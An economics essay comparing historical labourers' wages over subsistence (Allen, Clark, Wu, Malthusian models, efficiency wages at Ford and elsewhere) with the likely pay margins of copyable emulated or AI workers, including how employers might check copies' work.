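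Other evidence suggests that the lower figures are too low. After the plague, the government tried to hold wages down by law and had more success with annual contracts than with day labour. On the Berkeley estate in the west of England, auditors refused to approve higher pay for full-time workers until the 1360s. Many labourers therefore preferred day work, so day labourers may have earned more than men on annual contracts. The earliest annual figures also depend heavily on the assumed value of food and lodging, which makes up four-fifths of income in 1300–10 but less than a third by the 1840s.

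It also matters why labourers worked so few days, and Humphries and Weisdorf leave open whether they could not find more work or did not want it. The historian Christopher Dyer thinks many workers after the plague aimed for a certain amount of cash or goods and stopped once they had it. A man who did this still had a large margin but took part of it as free time. The one-dollar copy works every hour of the year, so it is best compared with what a labourer could have earned in a full year. If Dyer is right, that figure for 1400–10 is closer to 2.8 than to 1.3.

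### What did women and children add?

The father's wage alone understates what families had to live on. Allen's reply cites earlier work by Humphries and Sara Horrell, which found that men usually earned 70 to 80% of family income during the Industrial Revolution. Family income was therefore 25 to 43% higher than the father's wage, enough to raise a ratio of 2 to 2.5 or more. Spinning paid especially well between 1700 and 1775, when a southern farm labourer and a wife who spun for 40% of the year could together earn about 20% more than the respectability basket cost. Spinning machines then cut her wage, and the family's income fell back below that cost.

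Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf (2021), in *Beyond the male breadwinner*, follow a couple from age 15 to 75. The wife works full-time until she marries and then one or two days a week, and the couple save when they can. Before about 1400, and again between about 1550 and 1700, the couple could keep three children at the respectability standard only if every child who was old enough worked, in some decades for more than 300 days a year. After 1700, savings and the parents' earnings were enough. The couple seldom fell below the bare-bones standard except in old age or when all the children were at home, and even then mainly before the Black Death and in Tudor times.

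These families are lucky, because neither parent dies young, falls ill or leaves. In the parish records, about 40% of husbands died before 55. Until about 1830, a family whose father died or could not work needed child labour or poor relief. The earnings of women and children raise the usual margin by a quarter or more, but partly by using up time that is counted as free in the father's ratio.

### Are the prices and wages right?

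Martin Ravallion, an economist who helped create the World Bank's poverty line, rejects fixed baskets because poor people change what they buy when prices change. A basket that ignores a cheaper substitute overstates the cost of subsistence and understates how far wages exceeded it. Allen replies that the poor ate mostly grain and beans, so the substitution that mattered was between grains, which his method already allows for.

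Choosing the wrong grain can still make a large difference to the estimate. Greenwich Hospital in London paid much less for oatmeal than for wheat flour before 1815, but by the 1880s wheat flour was cheaper. At American shop prices in 2012, a bare-bones basket made with oatmeal cost $2.47 a day, while those made with rice, maize or wheat flour averaged $1.58. Using the oatmeal basket at those prices would have underestimated the ratio of wages to subsistence cost by more than a third.

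The cost of the bare-bones basket relative to the respectability basket is also uncertain. Schneider's figures imply that it costs about a third as much, but Horrell and colleagues put it at about half. If Horrell and colleagues are right, every ratio in the table of day wages and annual contracts is about 50% too high.

Judy Stephenson and other historians, cited in *Working for a Living?* (Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf, 2020), also doubt that British builders earned such high wages, because of how the building trades hired labour. Contractors supplied many of the workers, so a rate in a client's accounts may include the contractor's share. If contractors kept a fifth, for example, London's ratio of 3 would fall to 2.4.

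### The range of margins

On the newer standard, a father's full-time wage bought between slightly less than 1 and about 3 times his family's bare subsistence. Northern Italy, Vienna, Delhi and Beijing in the eighteenth century were at or near the bottom, and London was at the top. Most estimates for England outside London before 1800 are between 1.2 and 2, though those for the years after the Black Death are higher if labourers could have worked 250 days a year. At the same margins, a copy that costs $1 an hour to run would earn between nothing and about $2 an hour above that cost, which is within the factor of four that Hanson allows for emulations.

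The labourers in these figures needed roughly as much food in 1800 as in 1300, whereas better hardware can cut a copy's running cost year after year.

Labourers also had families to feed. A man with a ratio of 1 earned enough for four baskets. His own heavier diet took about one and a half, so he would have been comfortable with only himself to support. The rest of his income went to supporting his wife and raising the children who would replace him, so it belongs in subsistence for the same reason that depreciation belongs in a copy's running cost.

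A human generation takes about 25 years, so wages stayed well above subsistence for a long time after a disaster. English day wages still bought more than twice a family's subsistence 150 years after the Black Death. If a disaster destroyed half of all copyable workers and the machines they ran on, and the survivors could double every month, their numbers would recover in a month.

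## What decided the level of income in Malthusian economies?

Eighteenth-century labourers in London earned about three times what their families needed for bare subsistence, while labourers in Delhi and Beijing earned about enough for subsistence. Population could grow to strain the food supply in all three places, so population pressure alone cannot explain the gap. The usual explanation is that births and deaths balanced at a different income in each society, and that this income depended more on customs and disease than on productivity.

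### Where births equal deaths

The economic historian Gregory Clark explains the standard model in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter of *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He assumes that the birth rate rises with income, the death rate falls with income, and income falls as population grows, because more people have to share the same land. Clark writes y* for the income at which births equal deaths.

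His diagram has two panels, each with income along the bottom. In the upper panel, a rising line for births crosses a falling line for deaths at y*, which sets the level of income. In the lower panel, a downward-sloping curve called the technology schedule shows the income that goes with each population size, and so determines how many people can live at y*.

Consider the labourer from earlier who needs $2 a day to survive, and suppose that births and deaths each year per thousand people are:

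births = 24 + 4 × daily income

deaths = 51 − 5 × daily income

At $3 a day, births and deaths are both 36 per thousand people a year, so y* is $3 and the labourer's margin over the physical minimum is 1.5. At $4 there are 40 births and 31 deaths per thousand, so the population grows by 0.9% a year and income falls back to $3 as land becomes crowded. At $2.50 deaths exceed births, so the population shrinks and income rises back to $3.

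Farming methods do not appear in either equation. If better ploughs doubled what a given population could produce, income would rise to $6, births would rise to 48 and deaths would fall to 21. The population would then grow until income was back at $3. If pay falls with the square root of the number of workers, as in the earlier example with b = 0.5, the population would end up four times as large.

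Changes in births or deaths have a lasting effect on income. In a steady population, life expectancy at birth is 1,000 divided by the number of deaths per thousand people a year, so the example also shows how long people live on average.

| Change at every level of income | y* | Births and deaths per thousand | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | 36 | 28 years |
| 9 fewer births per thousand | $4 | 31 | 32 years |
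| 9 more deaths per thousand | $4 | 40 | 25 years |

Late marriage and epidemics can both raise income per person, but only late marriage also makes lives longer. Peace, clean water and better medicine lower income in the Malthusian model, because more people survive to share the land.

Clark's figures for England show that y* could change and could be well above what a worker needed to survive. The population was roughly steady around both 1400 and 1650, so income was at y* at both dates. An unskilled farm labourer's daily wage bought 18 pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine pounds in 1650. Two pounds a day would have kept him alive and fit for work.

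The worker's real margin was smaller, because he earned the wage only on working days and had a family to feed. If he worked 250 days a year and each member of his family of four ate Allen's 2,100 calories a day, his wage would have bought about 1.8 times the wheat they needed in 1400 and 0.9 times in 1650. Cheaper grains such as oats would have provided more calories for the same money. Either way, y*, the income at which births equal deaths, fell by half, so the birth or death schedule must have shifted.

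### Late marriage and plague

The highest birth rates on record are 50 to 60 births a year per thousand people, but pre-industrial England sometimes had fewer than 30. According to *The Preventive Check in Medieval and Pre-industrial England* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2011), by the early seventeenth century English women first married at over 25 on average and men at over 27. The demographer John Hajnal called this the European marriage pattern and linked it to the expectation that a couple would set up their own household. Saving for one took years, and longer when wages were low.

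Nobody knows exactly when the English began to marry late. One study of the medieval Lincolnshire fens puts the average age at marriage at about 22 for women and 26 for men. A study of Halesowen, a manor in the English Midlands, found that about half of the families in its sample had a child who probably married between 18 and 22. Late marriage may therefore explain much of England's margin in 1650, but whether it explains the margin in 1300 is less certain.

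The effect of a plague on income depends on whether it comes back. A single outbreak doesn't change the birth and death schedules. If it killed half the people in the example above, income would rise from $3 to $4.24, and about half the gain would be gone within 40 years. English day wages stayed high for much longer after the Black Death.

Recurring epidemics could explain this, because they raise the death rate at every income and so raise y* itself. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth have argued that war and disease raised European incomes permanently in this way. Their argument is compatible with *Technology and survival in preindustrial England*, which finds that mortality was the main force behind changes in population and income before the mid-fifteenth century, and that technology was the main force afterward.

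### Could better workshops raise income?

In Clark's model, better technology of any kind produces only more people. Sharp, Strulik and Weisdorf (2012), in *The determinants of income in a Malthusian equilibrium*, find that this holds for farming but not for industry. In their model, people farm or make manufactured goods, and parents divide their income between children and goods. The result takes four steps:

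1. Workers can move freely between farms and workshops, so both pay the same. A worker's wage, measured in manufactured goods, equals what one worker produces in industry.
2. Each child costs one unit of food. Parents have fewer children when food is expensive compared with goods, so births per adult = weight that parents put on children ÷ price of food.
3. The population is steady when each adult has one child who survives, so price of food = weight on children × share of children who survive.
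4. Dividing the wage by the price of food gives income measured in food.

income = productivity of industry ÷ (weight on children × share who survive)

If weavers learn to make twice as much cloth per day, a day's work buys more cloth, and food becomes expensive relative to it. Parents therefore buy more cloth and have fewer children, the population shrinks, and each farmer has more land. In the end income is twice as high. Deaths also affect income, as in Clark's model. If the share of children who survive falls from three in four to three in five, income rises by 25%.

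Sharp and colleagues tested this on English records from 1541 to 1830, using the pay of farm labourers in the south, the national death rate and an index of industrial productivity. The index joins two series at 1700, so they analysed the periods before and after 1700 separately. In their model, a 1% increase in either the death rate or industrial productivity raises pay by 1%.

| Period | Rise in pay from 1% more deaths | Rise in pay from 1% more industrial productivity |
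|---|---|---|
| 1541–1700 | 0.32% | 1.45% |
| 1700–1830 | 0.19% | 3.08% |

The estimates for industry are stronger than those for deaths, and neither differs significantly from the predicted 1%. The estimate for deaths falls just short of significance at the 5% level in the earlier period and well short in the later one. This may be partly because the model concerns child deaths, while the yearly data cover deaths at all ages. With Clark's wage series instead of Allen's, the figures for the earlier period become 0.20% and 1.24%, and neither is significant at the 5% level.

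The correlation between industry and pay could also have a different cause from the one in the model. *Prices, wages and fertility in pre-industrial England* (Klemp 2011) finds that higher farm wages strongly increased births, but does not find that higher food prices reduced them. If food prices did not discourage people from having children, better workshops must have raised pay in some other way, perhaps by increasing the demand for workers.

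### Did income really move births and deaths?

Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor (2011) tested the Malthusian model by comparing countries. They found that in the year 1500, countries with better technology had denser populations but not higher incomes per person, as the model predicts. The test's weak point is its income data, which came from the historian Angus Maddison. Clark thinks Maddison assumed that better technology must have raised living standards. In *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (2015), Wu suspects instead that the figures are flat because Maddison expected Malthusian stagnation. Later estimates show income per person doubling in England between 1270 and 1700 and nearly tripling in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500, while Italy and Spain stagnated or declined.

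English records allow a more direct test because they show whether births and deaths changed after pay did. Malthus called the fall in births during hard times the preventive check and the rise in deaths the positive check.

Kelly and Ó Gráda looked for the preventive check in the Middle Ages using the fines that unfree peasants paid their lord when a daughter married. On the manors of the bishops of Winchester between 1269 and 1347, a 10% rise in the price of wheat reduced marriages among poorer tenants by about 5% over two years. Marriages among richer tenants rose by about 4%, probably because these families sold grain and could buy land from indebted neighbours. Poorer cottagers rarely appear in the records, so the figures cover only peasants with some property.

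Kelly and Ó Gráda used the registers of 404 parishes for 1539 to 1800. In the second half of the seventeenth century, a 10% rise in real wages increased marriages by nearly 8% by the following year, and births by nearly 4%. A century later, the same rise increased births by less than 1% after two years.

*Was Malthus Right?* (Nicolini 2006) used national birth and death figures for 1541 to 1840 and the real wages of London labourers. Because higher pay can reduce deaths and more deaths can raise pay, Nicolini used a vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the past values of all of them. To separate cause from effect, he relied on births being unable to respond to a change in wages within the same year, since pregnancy takes nine months. He found that the positive check (lower wages raising deaths) vanished during the seventeenth century and the preventive check (lower wages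 reducing births) before 1740. After that, higher wages went with fewer births.

Newer work finds that the checks lasted longer. *The Race Between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) uses Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates of yearly earnings instead of day wages. This matters because people began to work more days, which raised their yearly earnings in a way that day wages don't show.

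| Effect of 10% higher earnings | 1570–1760 | 1761–1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Births | +9% | +5.4% |
| Deaths | −4.2% | no clear effect |

Rathke and Sarferaz (2014), in *Malthus and the Industrial Revolution*, allow the relationships to change gradually over time and also find that wages affected population growth until the nineteenth century. Nicolini's finding that the preventive check ended early therefore looks doubtful, although the studies agree that the effect of pay on deaths weakened before 1800.

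Poor relief may have helped to end the positive check, the rise in deaths when incomes fell. According to Kelly and Ó Gráda's *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages*, bad harvests killed many medieval tenants, but by 1650 the link between harvests and deaths was much weaker, even though real wages were falling. The link lasted another century in London. In both cases it disappeared when the authorities began to support the poor systematically.

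Crafts and Mills also estimate that the population could grow by 0.4% a year before 1760, and by 1.5% a year afterwards, without reducing pay. Between 1660 and 1780 the population rose from 5.3 to 7.2 million, or about 0.25% a year, and earnings grew by about 0.45% a year. England was therefore already escaping the Malthusian model before its factories spread. The model describes quite well the direction in which pay affected births and deaths, but the effect was weak enough for improving technology to raise pay anyway.

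### Why did income not creep upwards?

Wu argues that Malthus's mechanism cannot explain stagnation on its own. In his model, people consume bread, which stands for everything that helps a population grow, and flowers, which stand for everything people enjoy that adds little to their numbers. Population growth uses up any extra bread but not extra flowers, so living standards should keep rising if people keep getting better at growing flowers.

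growth in living standards = share of spending on luxuries × (growth in luxury productivity − growth in subsistence productivity)

If people spend half their income on luxuries and luxury productivity grows 0.1% a year faster than subsistence productivity, living standards rise by 0.05% a year, which makes them 65% higher after 1,000 years and about 150 times higher after 10,000. For living standards to stay flat, the two kinds of productivity must have grown almost equally fast for thousands of years. Wu considers this very unlikely, because craftsmen can keep their methods secret and divide up their work more easily than farmers can.

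English data support the distinction between bread and flowers. Wu measured wages by how much of each good they could buy. In the three centuries before 1800, only wages measured in cheap grains, barley and oats, noticeably affected births and deaths. Wages measured in wheat, beef or cotton had little effect. Barley and oats made up about a tenth of the economy.

Wu proposes that migration kept living standards from rising. People tend to leave places that have plenty of food but few luxuries, and they take their farming methods with them. Methods that feed more people therefore spread further than methods that make life pleasant. In his simulations, a slight tendency of this kind is enough to cancel a strong upward trend. The simulations show only that migration could have kept living standards flat. There is also less to explain if incomes in England and the Netherlands rose as much as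 the later estimates suggest.

Wu's model also implies a simple formula for the income margin. The population is steady when the money people don't spend on luxuries just buys the bread they need, so:

income margin = 1 ÷ (1 − share of spending on luxuries)

People who spend half their income on flowers have a margin of 2. Better flower-growing doesn't change the margin, but the same money buys more flowers.

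### Copying and deletion in place of births and deaths

For copyable workers, the decision to make a copy takes the place of birth, and deletion or eviction takes the place of death. A copy is evicted when its earnings no longer cover the rent on its hardware. The equilibrium margin is the ratio of pay to running cost at which new copies exactly replace lost ones.

How much deaths raise income depends on how strongly numbers respond to pay:

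rise in income = extra deaths per thousand ÷ change in the gap between births and deaths per extra dollar

In the labourer's example, each extra dollar widens the gap between birth and death rates by nine per thousand, so nine extra deaths per thousand raise income by a dollar. Real populations also respond slowly. With birth and death rates of around 30 per thousand, Crafts and Mills's figures for 1570 to 1760 imply that a 10% rise in earnings raises the annual population growth rate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

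Operators of copies would respond much more strongly, because every cent above running cost is profit on each new copy. Suppose they increase the number of copies by 10% a month for each cent that pay exceeds the $1 running cost, and 5% of copies disappear each month for reasons unrelated to pay. The number of copies then holds steady when pay is $1.005 an hour. If losses quadruple to 20% a month, pay rises to only $1.02. The percentages are invented, but they show that even heavy losses would add little to pay if copying responded this quickly. Operators can also pause a copy, store its file and restart it when pay recovers, so many of these losses would not be permanent.

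Disasters that destroyed hardware as well as copies would raise pay by more, but they would not raise the margin. If fires and floods destroyed an extra 10% of machines every year, the annual loss in the one-dollar example would rise from 30% to 40% of the purchase price. That would add 20 cents an hour to both pay and running cost, so the margin would still be 1. Copies would therefore face something like disease, but it would not keep their margin up as disease did for people.

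Late marriage has a weaker counterpart among emulated people. They wouldn't have to save up before being copied, as English couples did before marrying, but they could still refuse to be copied for low pay. An English couple who married at 18 instead of 25 might have had three extra children, too few to affect local wages, whereas copies of one willing emulation could fill every job. Late marriage has no counterpart among AI systems, because their owners decide whether to copy them.

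The cost of raising children has only a partial counterpart for copyable workers. Parents feed a child for years before it earns anything, and they weigh having children against other purchases. A copy can start work at once, its hardware counts as running cost, and all copies share the cost of one round of training.

Public support for the poor would also have a counterpart if a government paid the rent of copies that could not cover it. Fewer copies would then shut down when pay fell, so more would compete for work and pay would settle at a lower level. In the same way, anything that reduces deaths lowers y* in Clark's model.

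Spending on luxuries could keep pay above running cost for longer, at least among emulations that control their own money. If every family of copies spent a tenth of its pay on things that neither create new copies nor improve their work, each would need about $1.11 in pay for every $1.00 of running costs. A family that spent nothing on such things could offer the same work for $1.00. Thriftier copies could spread faster than thriftier people did in Wu's villages. Those people had to walk to richer places and could take generations to change how others lived, while a copy can move to a better-paid market as quickly as a network can transfer its file.

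## Would employers gain by paying copies more than they need?

Copy families that spend part of their pay on luxuries would lose ground to thriftier ones, provided that employers hire whoever asks for least. Employers of people often don't hire this way. Some pay an efficiency wage, because the extra pay earns back more than it costs. If copies responded to pay as people do, competition among them would not remove this extra pay, because employers would turn down offers to work for less. But most of the reasons for paying people extra disappear when the worker is a copy. The remaining reasons would justify a cent or two an hour of extra pay for work that an employer can easily check, and perhaps 20 cents for work that it can't.

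### Why employers pay people more than they must

IZA World of Labor's *Efficiency wages*, a survey of the research, describes four ways in which higher pay can make a workforce more productive. More and better people apply, so the firm can be choosier (selection). Fewer workers leave, which saves the cost of finding and training replacements (turnover). Workers take more care not to lose their jobs (discipline), and those who feel well paid tend to do better work (morale). In 1957 the economist Harvey Leibenstein described a fifth way, which matters in very poor countries, where workers who earn more eat more and can therefore do more work (nutrition).

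In each case the employer looks at the cost of a unit of work, not at the wage alone. Suppose packers will work for $10 an hour and pack 20 boxes in that time, so each box costs 50 cents. If they pack 23 boxes at $11, a box costs about 48 cents, and if they pack 24 at $12, it costs 50 cents again. The employer does best to pay $11, even if many other people would accept $10. In general, a 1% raise pays for itself if it increases each worker's output by at least 1%.

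Economists still disagree about whether any one of these effects is strong enough to lift wages above the level that fills a firm's vacancies. IZA World of Labor suggests they may matter more together, though their combined size is even harder to measure.

### Ford's five-dollar day

The most famous case is the Ford Motor Company, which in January 1914 raised minimum pay from about $2.34 to $5 a day for workers who qualified and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, used company records and accounts from the time to study the effects.

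| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of workers | 13,623 | 12,115 | 18,028 |
| Workers who left | 50,448 | 6,508 | 2,931 |
| Annual turnover | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Company profit | $27.1 million | $31.8 million | $40.3 million |

Absence on a typical day fell from 10% in October 1913 to 2.5% a year later. Allowing for the season and the existing trend, Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40 to 70%. Ford had expected the higher pay to cost $10 million in a year when it forecast profits of $20 million, but profits rose. It was also clearly paying more than it needed to, since 12,000 men gathered outside the plant in freezing weather looking for work in the week after the announcement.

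Other things changed around the time of the pay rise. Ford had installed its first moving assembly lines in 1913 and had already raised pay by 15% that October. A recession had reached Detroit, which made workers less willing to leave. In a separate 1986 study of Ford's pay, Raff estimated that the recession alone might explain up to half of the fall in turnover.

Selection explains little of the gain, because Ford wanted unskilled workers and most of them could learn their jobs in five to ten minutes. Savings on turnover explain little either. Raff and Summers calculate the full daily cost of a worker as:

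cost of a worker = wage + (interest rate + turnover rate) × cost of training a replacement

They generously estimate that training cost $30 a worker. Adjusted for the recession, the share of workers who left each day fell by 0.52 percentage points, which saved about 16 cents per worker per day, or about 6% of the pay rise. They accept that high turnover also disrupted the plant in ways this sum omits.

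Harder work is a better explanation. A foreman named Klann recalled that management wanted twice the work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". But assembly lines also made it easy to see who was slacking, so Ford should have had less need to buy effort with high pay. Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, concludes that efficiency wages are an implausible explanation, and that Ford shared its profits because it feared collective action by its workers. The case shows that a firm can double pay and prosper, but not that the higher pay made it prosper.

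### Warehouses, restaurants and online tasks

*The Payoffs of Higher Pay* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026) provides cleaner evidence from a large American company that set a minimum base pay of $15 an hour across its more than 40 warehouses. About half of the warehouses already paid that much, and workers in the others got raises of between 50 cents and $2. Executives set the policy without consulting regional managers, so local conditions did not determine who got a raise. Emanuel and Harrington compared how the warehouses changed over the following six months.

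For each extra $1 an hour, or 5.5% of average pay, the number of workers who left each month fell from 8.4 to 4.3 per 100. Unexcused absence fell by 18.6%, and boxes moved per hour of work rose by 5.7%, so the labour cost per box stayed the same. The raise happened during the pandemic, but the results were similar at another of the company's warehouses, which had raised pay by $2 an hour a few years earlier.

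Some of these gains came from keeping experienced people and some from changes in how people worked. About half of the fall in absence remained when Emanuel and Harrington compared each worker only with that worker's own earlier record. The company didn't track individual output, because a worker who stored boxes quickly but carelessly could slow down everyone else.

Other studies look more directly at discipline. Krueger's *Ownership, Agency and Wages* compares fast-food restaurants that a chain runs itself with those owned by local franchise holders. Managers at the chain's own restaurants have less reason to supervise closely, and those restaurants paid full-time crew 2% more and assistant and shift managers 9% more. Cappelli and Chauvin's *An Interplant Test of the Efficiency Wage Hypothesis* compares the plants of one manufacturing company. Disciplinary dismissals were rarer where the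 company's pay was further above other local wages, and also rarer where workers would have found it harder to get another job.

Hassairi (2016), in *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*, tried to separate discipline from selection. He used data from an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks. The experimenters offered about 1,800 people randomly varied pay for marking images as suitable or unsuitable for sensitive viewers. They warned that they would reject poor work, though they paid everyone. Hassairi measured how good people's other options were by the lowest pay they accepted. Higher pay led to more accurate work, but the difference between people with high and low minimums mattered about twice as much. An employer who raised pay would therefore gain more from attracting better workers than from getting more effort from the same ones.

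### The lowest pay that stops workers from shirking

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out how much extra pay is needed to keep workers from shirking. If fired workers could immediately find another job at the same wage, they would lose nothing by being fired, and everyone would shirk. An employer can prevent this by paying more than other firms, but every employer has the same reason to do so. When they all raise pay, they hire fewer people. Some workers are then unemployed, and the risk of joining them keeps the rest working.

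The size of the premium depends on these quantities, with all rates per year:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | lowest wage at which a worker prefers working to shirking |
| w̄ | what a person receives while out of work |
| e | what effort costs the worker, in dollars an hour |
| q | rate at which the employer catches a shirker |
| b | rate at which jobs end for other reasons |
| a | rate at which unemployed people find jobs |
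| u | share of workers who are unemployed |
| r | interest rate, which measures how much less people value later income |

The b here has nothing to do with the b in the earlier equation for total output. The formula follows in four steps:

1. A shirker saves e but risks the job. The expected loss is q times the difference between the value of having a job and the value of being unemployed. A worker therefore makes an effort only if a job is worth at least e ÷ q more than unemployment.
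2. Having a job brings in w − e, and being unemployed brings in w̄. This advantage doesn't last forever, because employed people lose jobs, unemployed people find them, and later income counts for less. The difference in value is (w − e − w̄) ÷ (a + b + r).
3. Setting this difference equal to e ÷ q gives w = w̄ + e + (e ÷ q) × (a + b + r).
4. When unemployment is steady, as many people find jobs as lose them, so a × u = b × (1 − u). This means that a + b = b ÷ u.

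w = w̄ + e + (e ÷ q) × (b ÷ u + r)

The first two terms add up to the lowest wage a worker would accept, and the last term is the premium. The premium is larger when shirkers are harder to catch, when effort is more unpleasant, when jobs end sooner and when unemployed people find work faster.

### The premium for a copy

Suppose the one-dollar copy is an emulated person, and 10 cents of its dollar pays for the extra rest it needs after making an effort. When out of work, it can live on 90 cents an hour from savings, so w̄ + e is $1.00, the running cost. Suppose also that an employer takes a year on average to catch a shirker, jobs last nearly seven years (b = 0.15), 5% of workers are unemployed and the interest rate is 5%.

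premium = ($0.10 ÷ 1) × (0.15 ÷ 0.05 + 0.05) = $0.305

The copy earns about $1.30 an hour, or 1.3 times its running cost. Unemployed workers need about four months to find another job at these rates. A shirker saves 10 cents an hour, or $876 a year, and would lose the same amount by losing the job. If the employer catches shirkers 100 times as fast, in less than four days on average, the premium falls to 0.3 cents an hour.

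Nobody can undercut this premium just by offering to work for $1.00. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that unemployed people would gladly take a job below the going wage, but they can't convincingly promise to work hard at that pay because they would lose nothing by being fired.

Copying does reduce the premium in another way. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume a fixed number of workers, who all have to support themselves while they look for a job. A stored copy costs almost nothing to keep, so millions of trained copies could wait for every one at work, and a copy that lost its job might never find another. In the formula, u would be close to 1.

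| Situation | Premium if the employer catches a shirker after a year | Premium if it takes under four days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of copies idle | 30.5 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Half of copies idle | 3.5 cents | 0.04 cents |
| Nearly all copies idle | 2 cents | 0.02 cents |
| 5% idle, interest at 800% a year | $1.10 | 1.1 cents |
| Nearly all idle, jobs last a month | $1.21 | 1.2 cents |

The last two rows show what could keep the premium up. Very fast growth would bring very high interest rates, which would make a copy care less about next year's income, so it would have less to lose from dismissal. Short jobs have the same effect. If an employer makes a copy for one eight-hour shift and then ends it, the copy has no future in the job to protect, so no reasonable wage would make dismissal a threat. To get honest work from it, the employer would have to check the results before the shift ended.

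A large pool of idle copies also weakens the kind of bargaining that Raff uses to explain Ford's pay. Ford could not easily have replaced 13,000 men who stopped work together, but an employer of copies could load trained copies from another family. If the switch stopped work for a day and each copy's output was worth $10 an hour, the employer would lose $240 per copy. Spread over a year's work, that is 2.7 cents an hour, which is the most extra pay the first family could demand.

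### Checking a copy's work

Shapiro and Stiglitz note that employers can pay lower wages if they supervise more closely. Copies make supervision cheaper, because an employer can give the same task to a second copy and compare the results.

Suppose each task takes an hour and a comparison always exposes a shirker. Repeating one task in 1,000 adds 0.1 cents an hour. A shirker then goes undetected for about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, and the premium is 3.5 cents when 5% of copies are idle. Repeating one task in 100 costs a cent and lowers the premium to 0.35 cents. The cheapest option is to repeat about one task in 170, which costs 0.6 cents for the checks and 0.6 cents for the premium. The total of 1.2 cents is far below the 30.5 cents for an employer who takes a year to notice shirking, and only half of it goes to the worker.

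The second copy should come from a different family, because two copies of the same mind could cut the same corner and produce matching results. Copies could also agree among themselves to work less hard, as American car workers often did in the early twentieth century, even on highly routine jobs.

Some work is hard to check by repeating it. Nobody may discover for years that a researcher ignored an awkward result or that a safety inspector skipped the last room. If an employer needs ten years on average to catch a shirker, the premium is $3.05 with 5% of copies idle, and 20 cents with nearly all of them idle. The fast-food wages fit this pattern, because the chains paid managers, whose work is harder to judge, a larger premium than crew. But employers sometimes increase pay and supervision together. Ford greatly increased the proportion of supervisors while doubling pay, probably because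 one slow worker on an assembly line could now hold up many others.

### Turnover, selection and morale

Most people who leave a job take their experience with them. If replacing a worker costs $2,000 and annual turnover is 100%, preventing all departures would be worth up to 23 cents an hour per worker, spread over the 8,760 hours in a year. A trained copy can start at once, so if loading a replacement wastes one hour of computing at $1 an hour, the same calculation gives about a hundredth of a cent an hour.

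This assumes that the employer can keep a saved version of the copy that left. If the copy's family holds the only file, whatever the copy has learned about the business leaves with it, so the employer has some reason to pay it to stay. An employer could avoid this by writing a right to the saved file into the contract. The cost of the original training is separate, because somebody has to recover it however rarely copies leave.

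Paying more to attract better applicants makes sense when an employer can't tell good workers from bad ones in advance. With copies, it can test one and hire a thousand more that are exactly as good, provided it can verify that they match the one it tested. A $1,000 test spread over a thousand copies that each work for a year costs about a hundredth of a cent an hour. Hassairi found that attracting better workers was the larger of the two effects of higher pay on Mechanical Turk, so copying removes the more important reason for high pay there.

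Morale is harder to dismiss as a reason to pay more, at least for emulated people. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *The firm* describes a dispute at Firestone's tyre factory in Decatur, Illinois. In 1994 Firestone cut new workers' pay by 30% and replaced eight-hour shifts with twelve-hour ones. The workers went on strike, and after ten months they returned on worse terms. Crashes involving faulty Firestone tyres later killed 271 people, and most of the faulty tyres came from Decatur. Dates on the tyres showed that the regular workers had made most of the faulty ones, either after Firestone announced the cuts or after the strike ended, although many people had blamed the inexperienced workers hired during the strike. CORE Econ thinks the regular workers were probably retaliating, though nobody can prove it.

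An emulation of someone who used to earn $100 an hour would remember that wage and might resent earning $1. A thousand copies of that person would all resent it at once, which could do more damage than the mixed feelings of a human workforce. But the employer could first test the low wage on one copy, and if it worked badly, hire from a family that was content with a dollar. Employers would pay extra for morale only if no equally capable family worked well without it. In that case, the warehouse results give a rough idea of how much extra they would pay. An employer there could pay 5.5% more at no extra cost per box, which would be 5.5 cents an hour for the one-dollar copy. Part of that gain came from workers who stayed longer, so the figure for morale and effort alone is probably smaller.

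### Making the whole family liable

Economists have long asked why employers would pay a premium to discourage shirking when they could demand a deposit instead. The worker would hand over this deposit, called a performance bond, at the start and lose it if caught shirking. In the example above, a deposit of $876 would give the copy as much to lose as the 30-cent premium does. If the deposit earned ordinary interest for the copy, it would not raise the wage.

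Shapiro and Stiglitz give two reasons why bonds are rare. Many workers don't have the money, and borrowing it doesn't help if they can escape the debt by going bankrupt. More importantly, an employer could falsely accuse workers of shirking and keep their deposits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell who was right. Promising higher pay later in a career has a similar problem, because the employer gains by firing people just before they reach it. At Ford, workers had to wait six months to qualify for the five-dollar day, and some feared being fired just before then, though the company did not do this.

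According to Hassairi, Carmichael argued for bonds in 1985, and Shapiro and Stiglitz replied that requiring a deposit attracts worse workers, just as low pay does. Akerlof and Katz found that, in a variety of simple cases where workers post no deposit at the start, a firm does better to pay a premium than to tolerate shirking early in the contract.

These objections are weaker for copies. An employer that has already tested a copy family doesn't have to worry that a deposit will attract a worse family. An outsider could also settle a dispute by restarting a saved version of the copy with the same instructions and watching what it does. But emulated people might refuse to allow that. Hanson expects uploads to be extremely careful with their files, because a thief who obtained one could make millions of copies and force them to work.

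Lenders and employers could also hold copies responsible for one another. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse a loan to any upload if another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the family as a whole. He also considers making all copies responsible for what any one of them does, with fines as the usual punishment. An employer could apply the same rule to work and dismiss the whole family if one member shirks.

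Suppose a family has 1,000 copies working for the same employer. If all 1,000 can lose their jobs because one shirks, each job needs to be worth only a thousandth as much to make shirking a bad choice for the family, so the 30.5-cent premium shrinks to 0.03 cents. The result is the same if all 1,000 copies shirk together, because the employer will then catch the first one 1,000 times sooner.

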